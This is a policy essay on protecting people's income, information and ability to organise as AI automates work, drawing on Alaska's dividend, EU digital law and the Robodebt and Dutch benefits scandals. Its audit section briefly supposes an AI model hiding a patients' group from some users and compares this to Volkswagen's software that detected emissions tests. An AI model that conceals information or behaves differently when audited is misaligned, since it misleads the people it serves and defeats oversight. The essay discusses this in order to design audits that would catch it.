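In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports both cash and capital. He thinks a basic income could be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also suggests universal capital accounts, a form of universal basic capital. The United States already opens investment accounts for some children at birth, and Anthropic (2026) would gradually extend them to all working-age adults and allow the accounts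 to hold shares in AI companies.

Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, but he doesn't say who could stop the payments. If Congress funded a basic income each year, Congress could stop it. The accounts would be harder to take away, but they would need to be very large for anyone to live on them.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, so it is the best place to see what happens when a government wants to keep the money. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Permanent Fund. The state can't spend the principal, only the fund's earnings. For more than thirty years, a formula in ordinary law set the dividend, and the state paid it automatically.

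By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars. The legislature failed to agree on a solution, so at the end of June Governor Bill Walker acted alone and vetoed about half the money for dividends to more than 600,000 people. Just over three months later, each person received $1,022 instead of more than $2,000, the Juneau Empire reported.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment and the dividend law together required the state to pay the dividend automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve tax revenue for a particular purpose. The amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the court held that this exception didn't cover the fund's income. A dividend therefore needs an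 appropriation, a yearly vote by the legislature to spend the money, which the governor can veto. The Alaska Department of Law pointed out that the ruling also made the legislature's own cut in 2017 lawful.

So the constitution protected the fund but not the payment. After the ruling, Wielechowski called for an amendment to protect the formula too, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017).

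Voters reacted, but they did not get the formula back. In 2018 Walker gave up his campaign for re-election, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and make up for the earlier cuts. The legislature wouldn't fund the promise. Dunleavy made deep cuts to the state university and other services, which led to a campaign to recall him. In 2022 some supporters of the dividend hoped a constitutional convention would guarantee it. About 70% of voters rejected the convention, which could also have changed much of the rest of the constitution.

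The legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Newspaper columnist Larry Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* that candidates promise dividends every election year. Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* that Walker, who was running for governor again that summer, promised instead to end the dividend with a last payment of $10,000.

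Alaskans were in a much stronger position than people who live on AI rents would be, because they had jobs and the dividend was a small part of most households' income. They still couldn't make the state follow its own dividend formula, and many didn't want it to, because the money would have had to come from public services or a new income tax. Walker was trying to close a deficit and made the same cut for everyone, so nobody lost the dividend for opposing him. A universal payment seems to protect individuals fairly well if the law requires equal treatment, but it protected the population as a whole much less.

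### Norway's fund

Norway invests its oil revenue abroad through a fund and uses the returns to help pay for public services. Trammell and Ho consider this closer to universal basic services than to Alaska's model. A guideline from 2001 limits the government's spending from the fund, on average, to the expected return after inflation, originally 4% of the fund's value a year and 3% since 2017. For a fund worth 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion), 3% is 600 billion kroner, or more than 100,000 kroner per Norwegian. The central bank manages the investments, but parliament controls the withdrawals and can depart from the guideline by an ordinary vote, as it did during the pandemic, when it took out more than 3%.

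A government can't easily withhold a dissident's share of a road or a school, but it can refuse them an operation or a flat. Services therefore protect people only where officials have little discretion over who gets them. Services can also get worse without people noticing. Every Alaskan could see that half the dividend was missing, but patients may not notice a hospital budget that falls by 2% a year. A country that combined a modest cash payment with services open to everyone would have some protection against both problems.

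### Safeguards, and how each can fail

A constitutional entitlement would fix the weakness in Alaska's law by requiring the treasury to pay without a yearly vote. It would also have to protect the payment's value from inflation and let each person sue for it. It would fail if the government could change the constitution on its own. Hungary's governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and passed a new constitution the following year.

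Even an unconditional payment needs rules about who can receive it, and those rules can turn into conditions. Alaskans must apply for the state's dividend every year and prove that they live there. The state also refuses the dividend to people it sentenced for a felony during the qualifying year. Under a rule like that, a government could take away protesters' income by making it a felony to block a road, even if the law never mentioned protest. It would be safer to keep paying each person until the payer proves to a court that they have died, moved away or already received the money.

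An independent custodian, such as a central bank or a trust, could hold the fund and pay recipients by a fixed rule. Its independence depends on who can appoint and dismiss its leaders, and on whether AI companies can offer them jobs afterwards. In January 2010 Argentina's president dismissed the governor of the central bank for refusing to release reserves. A judge reinstated him, but he resigned within weeks. A custodian that nobody could dismiss would also be dangerous, because recipients could not correct it. Several bodies could each appoint some of its members, and recipients could elect others.

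Having several payers helps if they are independent. Suppose a household receives $1,500 a month and needs at least $900. A single payer can leave it with nothing, but if three payers send $500 each, losing one still leaves $1,000. If all three payments arrive in the same bank account, though, freezing that account cuts off all of them. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The accounts were linked to protests by truck drivers and their supporters. Most reopened within about a week, but it took until January 2024 for a federal court to rule that using the powers had been unreasonable.

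People who have savings can wait for a court to act. Six months of payments in advance would support a family through a long campaign, but at $1,500 a month that is $9,000 per person, which few governments could pay at once. Raising the monthly payment by 5% would build the same reserve in ten years if people saved the extra money. Many wouldn't, and inflation or a frozen account could make the savings useless when people needed them.

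Shares give people an income, and also a say in the company if the shares have votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with about 13% of its shares because most of his have ten votes each. Millions of small shareholders would also have little reason to study each decision, since one vote almost never matters. A public fund could vote on their behalf with less effort overall. Trammell and Ho also mention company rules that would let minority shareholders veto certain changes.

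If people can sell their shares, ownership may soon become concentrated again. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them for very little, and insiders gained control of the companies. Each seller gets cash, but everyone else then faces a more powerful owner. Trammell and Ho cite this as one reason to give people capital rather than money to buy it.

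When the United States settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971, about 80,000 people received shares in new Native corporations and could not sell them for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban until a corporation's own shareholders vote to lift it. The corporations stayed Native-owned, but people born after 1971 had to inherit shares or wait for their corporation to issue new ones. A ban on sales also prevents people from selling shares to pay for a lawsuit or a move abroad. The ban has to cover borrowing too, or people could sign their future dividends over to a lender.

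Finally, the payer's records should be out of reach of the police and political parties. US agencies can buy data that people have shared with companies and analyse it in bulk, and Amodei wants to end this. A ban would have to cover payment records, or the police could buy records they aren't allowed to demand. Legal protections can still fail. In 2025 the US tax agency agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for, and it handed over thousands before a federal judge ruled that it had broken the law.

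### Switches that citizens hold

These safeguards all depend on officials obeying the courts. Giving citizens switches that control machines is supposed to work even if officials disobey. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme case in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment with a device that can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then withhold machines as workers now withhold labour. In Restrepo's model, a general strike might eventually cut output by only 1%. If citizens had switches for 30% of the computing power and half of the citizens used theirs, output would fall by roughly 15%, unless the owners had spare capacity.

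Trammell and Ho admit that switches on critical infrastructure could be immensely risky. A blackout would harm hospital patients long before it harmed the owners of AI systems, and criminals or foreign governments could steal or hack the switches.

Another problem is holdouts, people who can block everyone else until they get what they want. Suppose a power station has 1,000 essential parts, and a different person can switch off each one. Any of them could demand money to keep the station running. Even if nobody did, the station would run on only about 37% of days if each person had a one in a thousand chance of accidentally switching off their part on a given day. If the switches instead controlled 1,000 separate servers doing similar work, about one server would stop each day, and a single holdout would have almost no power.

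Pausing the machines only if a set share of switch-holders, such as 20%, voted for it could also deal with holdouts. But people would then have to organise, and a government that watched them could stop the organisers first. The most plausible version would probably use a secret vote, pause only interchangeable commercial computing, and restart it automatically after a few days.

Nobody has tried this. Its basic weakness is that the owner or the state would physically control the machines, so either could remove the switches unless citizens could check that they still worked. A shutdown would also reduce the revenue that pays for everyone's income, so people would need reserves to sustain it, as strikers do.

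### Taxes that would survive automation

A right to a payment is worth little if the tax that funds it stops raising money. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider taxation in two stages. In the first, people do little paid work but still consume most of what the economy produces. If wages are 5% of output, a 100% tax on them would raise at most 5% of output. The main tax would therefore be on consumption, which would reach both existing wealth and any remaining wages when people spent them.

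In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it, for example to build more data centres. Taxes on human consumption miss that share, so governments have to tax the AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. If AI capital worth 100 grew by 10% a year, a 4% tax would collect 4 and the capital would still grow by 6.

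A token tax charges for the text that an AI system processes. Korinek and Lockwood would at first limit it to final users. Taxing the AI that does a bakery's accounts would raise the cost of making bread and discourage investment, whereas taxing a household's AI tutor would work like an ordinary sales tax. This limit makes economic sense, but it could put people at a disadvantage in a dispute with a business. A mother appealing against a refused operation would pay tax on the AI that drafts her appeal, while the insurer opposing her would pay none on its own AI. A tax-free allowance for each person would largely solve this.

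Korinek and Lockwood also recommend taxing rents heavily, because a company with the only good AI accountant would still sell its services if it kept less of the rent. But rent is hard to tell from a fair reward for a risky investment. Public funds and shares avoid some of these difficulties, since their owners receive part of the profits whatever form they take. Korinek and Lockwood consider them useful preparation for a future that is hard to predict.

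### Fixing the rules early without locking in mistakes

Anthropic would start the capital accounts now because they take time to grow. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years but only $1,400 in five. Anthropic leaves basic income, sovereign wealth funds and taxes on AI use for a time when unemployment is at a record high, and says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that situation. By then, if Acemoglu and Robinson's bargaining model is correct, workers would have lost much of the leverage they need to win a lasting right.

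Legislators could pass the rules now and start payments only if they become necessary. OpenAI suggests cash support that would expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. People would have to trust whoever measures the disruption, so an independent body should choose the statistics and publish them.

The main objection to entrenching a rule, or making it unusually hard to change, is that entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones. Germany put strict limits on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009. By 2025 the parties forming the next government wanted to borrow far more for defence and infrastructure, and they had to rush an amendment through the outgoing parliament because they would not have had the required two-thirds majority in the new one. If Alaska's constitution had guaranteed the dividend formula in 2016, the state would have had to cut more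 elsewhere, raise taxes or use up its savings faster. A constitution that tied everyone's income to a consumption tax could fail altogether in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage.

The objection is stronger against fixing an amount or a particular tax than against fixing how a government may make cuts. A constitution could leave the size of the payment to ordinary law but require that any cut apply equally to everyone and begin only after the next election. Under that rule, Walker could still have proposed halving the dividend, but Alaskans would have elected a new legislature that November before losing any money. The delay would have cost a state already in deficit more than $600 million.

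## Protect independent information and the means to organise

Even if nobody could cut off its income, the family that was refused an operation would struggle to contest the decision if its AI assistant hid other refusals or if patients were afraid to meet. The EU has some of the most detailed rules on both problems, but as of December 2026 several of the most important are delayed, untested or still under negotiation.

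### Publishing a model's instructions

If a company has to publish its assistant's hidden instructions, outsiders can see when it changes them. Some companies already publish this kind of guidance voluntarily. Anthropic began publishing the instructions for its Claude apps in 2024, and OpenAI publishes a long document on how its models should behave, including on political subjects. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions, so people could quickly trace the chatbot's praise of Hitler to a new line in them.

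Governments can also demand disclosure as customers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and let companies show this partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. But a government that can read these instructions may also want to dictate them. The same order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of the models.

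Publishing the text won't expose a slant if the company runs a different text or if the slant comes from training. An inspector with access to the company's servers could find out whether the two texts match. Outsiders have to test the AI's answers to detect a slant that comes from training.

### Outside audits

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services that about a tenth of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces these rules itself (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT, which has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights, pay for a yearly independent audit, and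 give approved researchers access to data.

The EU's Digital Services Act could help outsiders find omissions. It requires companies to assess risks to media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, therefore expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data-access rules to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

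However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. It is unclear whether the rules cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that they do, because companies must also assess "related systems". If ChatGPT answers the mother's question without searching, the answer may fall outside the rules.

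Enforcement is also slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, two years after opening the case. Some experts want a separate agency to enforce the EU's digital laws, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

An audit also has to be large and realistic enough to detect the problem. Suppose an assistant hides a patients' group from 1% of its users. An audit with 50 randomly chosen accounts would have a 61% chance of missing this, compared with 5% for an audit with 300. If the 1% are people who have complained before, auditors would do better to give their accounts a history of complaints. The accounts also have to look ordinary. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions only then.

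Public broadcasters have shown that a large audit of AI assistants is possible. In 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, but they were looking mainly for errors and poor sourcing rather than omissions.

### Independent media and public AI

Auditors can find omissions only if somebody has reported the missing facts. The EU's Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, is meant to protect the people who report such facts. Media companies must disclose their owners, and governments must give public broadcasters adequate and predictable funding. Very large platforms must warn a media outlet before removing its work, and usually give it 24 hours to respond.

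According to *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (Pitz, 2026), platforms' first reports under this last rule gave an incomplete picture of how often they still intervene. *Institutionalising platform dependence* (van Drunen, 2026) argues that the law may strengthen platforms' power over journalism because it relies on them to run the procedure. The rule also leaves out search engines, so it wouldn't help a newspaper whose investigation ChatGPT ignored.

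Public media and public AI systems could give people a source that no AI company owns, but then the government may control the budget. *The EMFA and safeguards to media pluralism* (Albanesi, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) describes underfunding as one way to put pressure on public broadcasters. The United States used to approve money for public broadcasting two years ahead, partly to protect it from politics. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation that distributed the money announced within weeks that it would close.

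Germany protects its public broadcasters' funding more strongly. An independent commission calculates what the broadcasters need, and households pay a fee that the states set on its advice. When one state blocked an increase of 86 cents a month in 2020, the Constitutional Court imposed the increase the following year. The states also failed to approve the next recommended increase, and the broadcasters went back to court. A public AI service could use the same model, with a fee that an independent body sets and courts can enforce.

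Apertus may be the nearest thing to a public AI system. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 and published its weights, training methods and sources of training data, so outsiders can check what went into it. But a state can stop funding a model, and the family's complaint is against a public authority. Universities or libraries would be better placed to run a public assistant than the ministry that pays people's income.

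People can also run an open model on their own device, so that no company sees their questions. This protection fails if someone else controls the device. In October 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, Apple removed from its app store a map that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. A phone maker could remove an AI model in the same way, so people need devices that let them install software without the maker's permission.

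### Encrypted messages

Patients who have found each other need to talk without the authority listening. Free apps such as Signal already let them do this with end-to-end encryption. The main dispute over encryption in Europe is about "chat control", critics' name for a proposed law against child sexual abuse.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and two other companies voluntarily scan some private messages for abuse images. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a temporary law allows this for unencrypted content until 3 April 2028. Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law too. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports from a leaked document that the Irish government, which chairs the talks among member states, has since proposed dropping the explicit protection for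 encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. German lawyers warn that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them.

The European Parliament wants scanning only of suspects, and only with a judge's permission, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The next round of talks is on 8 December. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

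Scanning does find people who abuse children, so the case for it is serious. But a scanner that checked a billion photos a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would flag 10,000 innocent photos daily. The greater danger for protesters is that once phones contain a scanner, a government could make it look for leaflets instead of abuse images by changing the list of what it searches for. Searching one suspect's phone under a court order carries much less of this risk.

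Even where the law allows it, encryption hides what people write but not necessarily who writes to whom, and that information may be enough to identify an organiser.

### Facial recognition in public

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious crimes listed in the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the other conditions. A country must first pass its own law allowing such uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

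Police can still film a march and identify people the next day. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, notes that the ban doesn't cover recorded footage. The Act will require authorisation to search such footage for people's identities and forbid untargeted searches, but the EU postponed these rules in July 2026. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the original Act.

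| Use | What the AI Act requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| Police identify people live in public | Banned, with the exceptions above | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Police search recorded footage | A link to a specific offence, and authorisation | From 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| Public authorities use systems they installed before that date | The same rules, if the design hasn't changed significantly | By 2 August 2030 |
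| Security services act for national security | Nothing, because the Act doesn't apply | No date |

Someone deciding whether to march will care little whether the police recognise them at once or a week later if the result is the same fine or lost payment. Data protection law still limits what police can do with recorded faces, but the AI Act's clearest rule on facial recognition doesn't apply when police identify people later. The national security exemption could be an even wider loophole. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* describes an investigation that found France had led a group of governments in pushing for such loopholes. Any member state can set stricter rules than the Act and could, for example, ban police from using facial recognition on footage of peaceful protests.

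### What a union can do for people without jobs

Human rights treaties protect everyone's right to form an association, but they don't require anyone to negotiate with it. Labour law often requires employers to bargain with a union, but people without employers lose that protection. They would need a similar right to bargain with whoever pays them.

Tenants in Sweden and pensioners in Italy have organisations that negotiate for them whether or not they have jobs. Under a 1978 law, the Swedish Union of Tenants bargains with landlords over the rents of most rental homes, for members and non-members alike. In Italy, pensioners make up nearly half the membership of CGIL, the country's largest union federation, and negotiate with local councils over services and charges.

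An association can also find out things its members can't learn alone. If 400 patients send in their refusal letters and 300 of the letters cite the same rule, the association has evidence of a policy, whatever the assistants tell people. It could then pay for one test case on behalf of all the patients, or demand seats on the board of the fund that pays their income.

Such groups still have little to withhold. In 1915 more than 20,000 households in Glasgow refused to pay a rent increase, and the British government froze rents that year. But shipyard and munitions workers had threatened to strike in support of the tenants during the war. People who live on a payment could also withhold rent, but a government could pay the landlord directly.

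Organisations of people on benefits have tended to be short of money. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented American welfare recipients, had just over 20,000 paying members at its peak in 1969. It relied on funding from churches and foundations, and accepted a contract worth more than $400,000 from the US Labor Department even though it was campaigning against government policy. It closed in 1975, deep in debt.

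Money from AI companies would be no safer. In 2025 OpenAI's foundation gave about $40 million to some 200 American non-profits. The recipients could spend it as they liked, but a group that hopes for another grant has a reason not to criticise the donor. Italian pensioners pay their own membership dues, but most have the state pension agency deduct them, so the agency knows who the members are and could stop collecting.

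Vouchers could solve part of the problem. Seattle gives residents $100 in vouchers to donate to candidates in local elections. A country could similarly let each adult direct $5 a month of public money to an association of their choice. With 10 million adults, that would come to $600 million a year. An independent custodian would have to distribute the money without telling the government who chose what, and courts rather than ministers would have to decide which associations qualify.

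Without protection for independent information and the means to organise, a government could exclude its critics. Russia's 2012 "foreign agents" law at first required groups that received foreign money and engaged in political activity to register. In 2021, Russian courts dissolved Memorial, the country's best-known human rights organisation, citing breaches of that law.

### Using AI to organise

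AI could reduce how much money these associations need. Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, although insurers reversed their decision in 44% of the appeals, according to the health research organisation KFF. Free AI tools now draft such appeals. If people used them to appeal against 10% of refusals, many more patients would probably get their treatment, even if the additional cases were weaker. The same tools could translate leaflets, sort thousands of refusal letters and explain the law on demonstrations, work that a small group can't afford to pay people to do.

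But authorities have AI too, and can answer 10,000 appeals as easily as patients can write them. AI therefore helps patients most where they previously didn't appeal because a lawyer cost too much. It helps less where the authority can decide how much weight to give an appeal.

AI may also help a large group agree on what it wants. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine, involving more than 5,000 people in Britain. People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One AI model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose the draft with the best overall ranking, people criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less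 divided. Their conclusions weren't binding on anyone.

In a larger exercise in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's proposals more than a million times. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. Residents agreed on far more than they had expected to, but local officials had chosen the question and were free to ignore the answers. Deliberation can help a movement clarify its demands, but it doesn't give the movement more power to get them met.

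Google built the AI for both exercises. This was harmless when people were discussing the future of Bowling Green, but it would matter a great deal if they were discussing a tax on Google. Participants could protect themselves by running the same opinions through another company's model and voting on the final wording.

An assistant that helps someone challenge an institution needs stricter independence. Lawyers must act in their client's interest and keep what they learn confidential. Sam Altman warned in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT had no such legal protection. OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, and its advertisers could include an insurer that refuses claims.

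These tools would be independent only if they were run by an organisation whose leaders the users can vote out, such as a union, a patients' association or a cooperative. The organisation would need its own income and a copy of the model that the developer can't alter. The law should protect its records as it protects a lawyer's. An assistant from the payer or a large AI company can still be useful, but people shouldn't have to rely on it to organise against that payer or company.

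### When every provider depends on the same supplier

Suppose a country has three AI assistants, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will be unavailable at once only one millionth of the time. If all three run in the same data centre and fail only when it does, they will all be unavailable 1% of the time. Having several providers protects people from one owner's decisions, but not from the decisions of a supplier that all the providers share.

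This already affects tools that people use to organise. Signal is a non-profit and can't read its users' messages, but it rents servers from Amazon. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Signal stopped working for many people. Amazon has also cut off a customer deliberately. It stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Parler went offline for about a month. Many people welcomed the decision, but it showed that a hosting company can take a social network offline within days.

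Governments can act through these suppliers. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. A single US government order could also cut off a European patients' group from every American AI assistant, even if the group had several to choose from.

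Relying on the same chip supplier is a less immediate danger than relying on a rented data centre, where access can end in minutes. Even Apertus, the Swiss public model, was trained on thousands of chips from the American company Nvidia. If the United States banned further sales, the chips in Switzerland would keep working, and the Swiss would have years to look for replacements. A union or public broadcaster could therefore buy its own servers to run a modest model, even if it uses a better one from a large company every day. It could also switch off the outside service for a day each year to check whether its members can still reach each other and get answers.

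## Keep a working way to overturn automated decisions

In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, governments used automated systems to accuse people on benefits of owing money or committing fraud, and the accusations were often wrong. Many victims eventually got refunds and compensation, but some Australians may still be waiting in 2028. The victims needed help from lawyers, reporters and politicians who didn't work for the agencies that had accused them. New laws entitle people to an explanation and a decision by a human, but these rights achieve little if that human relies on the same AI system.

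### Robodebt in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The scheme took each person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. People had to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier, or the government said they owed it money.

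The scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials then left averaging out of their proposal to the Cabinet and falsely wrote that the method of assessing income wouldn't change.

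People could appeal to a tribunal, and many won. But the agency didn't challenge these rulings in court, where a judge might have stopped the whole scheme, and it kept using averaging on everyone else. In 2017, the government didn't reappoint Terry Carney, a tribunal member who rejected averaging in several cases that year.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued in the Federal Court in early 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The agency cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging that month and began refunds the next year.

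A class action brought the victims about A$112 million more in 2021. The Labor Party then won the 2022 election after promising a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to hand over documents and testify. Documents from the inquiry gave victims grounds to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was, so they reopened the case.

In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants to share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. Those who claim for individual losses should be paid by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion, but the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

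### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimates, and repay any excess later. In 2013 the tax authority began using a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. When the model selected a family, the authority stopped their payments while an official investigated. The official couldn't see the reasons for the score.

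Much of the harm came from the rules officials then applied. The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove what they had paid for childcare had to return the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 but couldn't document €200 of its own contribution could owe it all back. Officials also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as dishonest or grossly negligent, which meant they couldn't repay in instalments. The Venice Commission, an international body of constitutional lawyers, reported in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that about 94% of these labels were unjustified.

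Some parents won in the lower courts. The authority appealed, and the highest administrative court took its side until October 2019.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, the tax authority's chief legal adviser, warned in a memo that stopping the benefits had been illegal and that about 300 parents should get compensation. The memo led to no action, according to DutchNews.nl's *Senior civil servants did see ‘explosive’ benefit scandal memo* (2021). Lawyers for the parents, the national ombudsman and journalists at the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper Trouw kept raising the issue. So did two members of parliament, Renske Leijten of the opposition and Pieter Omtzigt, whose own party was in government. Leijten later told parliament that the memo became public only because of Omtzigt's persistent questions. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

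By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament. Victims whose cases have been fully assessed receive about €40,400 on average. But judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

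Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for the compensation, and aims to complete it by the end of 2027. In September 2025, officials warned in a memo that victims were not getting all the relevant documents about their cases. Her ministry says the memo never reached her, according to de Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

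Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013. It flagged possible fraud, sent the claimant a questionnaire, applied fixed rules to the case, issued a finding and began collecting money. The rules required a finding of fraud whenever someone didn't answer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency had sent it to online accounts they no longer used.

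In two years, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system accused about 40,000 people of fraud, most of them wrongly. An early state review found that 93% of the automated findings it checked were mistaken. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that people lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that when their lawyers asked for the evidence of fraud, the state had none.

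A university law clinic, a trade union and local reporters put pressure on the agency, which changed the system in 2015 and later repaid money it had wrongly taken. Compensation for the other damage took until January 2024, when a judge approved $20 million for about 3,000 people. A 2019 ruling had reduced the number who could claim, according to the State of Michigan (2022). The remaining claimants won the right to damages by a single vote in the state's supreme court, which had never before allowed damages for this kind of violation (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's leaders were not personally liable.

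Steve Gray, who had run the law clinic, became head of the agency in 2019 and resigned the following year. Like Palmen, he found that he couldn't repair the damage quickly even when he was in charge.

### The SyRI ruling

Dutch campaigners stopped another system without having to prove that it had wrongly accused anyone. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies combine their records on an area's residents, including work, benefits, debts and housing, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and two writers sued in 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them.

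In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to reveal how the system calculated risk, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check the results. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

The case took about two years, much less time than repairing the damage from the other systems. It was possible because Dutch law at the time let organisations sue in the public interest. The plaintiffs also needed money, which a union funded by its members' dues could help provide.

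### What worked, and for whom

Outsiders forced most of the corrections. Officials inside the agencies gave early warnings in Australia and the Netherlands, but these had little effect until an inquiry or a member of parliament made them public. Appeals helped individuals but did not stop the systems. The Dutch and Australian victims needed help from journalists and politicians as well as courts, and Australia's second settlement depended on a change of government.

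The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) concluded that the Dutch rule of law did work eventually. That is fair, but "eventually" could be too late for people with no other income. Many of the Dutch and Australian victims had jobs, or relatives who could help them. They were also small minorities in countries where most people earned their own living and paid the taxes that funded the refunds. Most of the lawyers and reporters who helped them didn't depend on the agency they were challenging.

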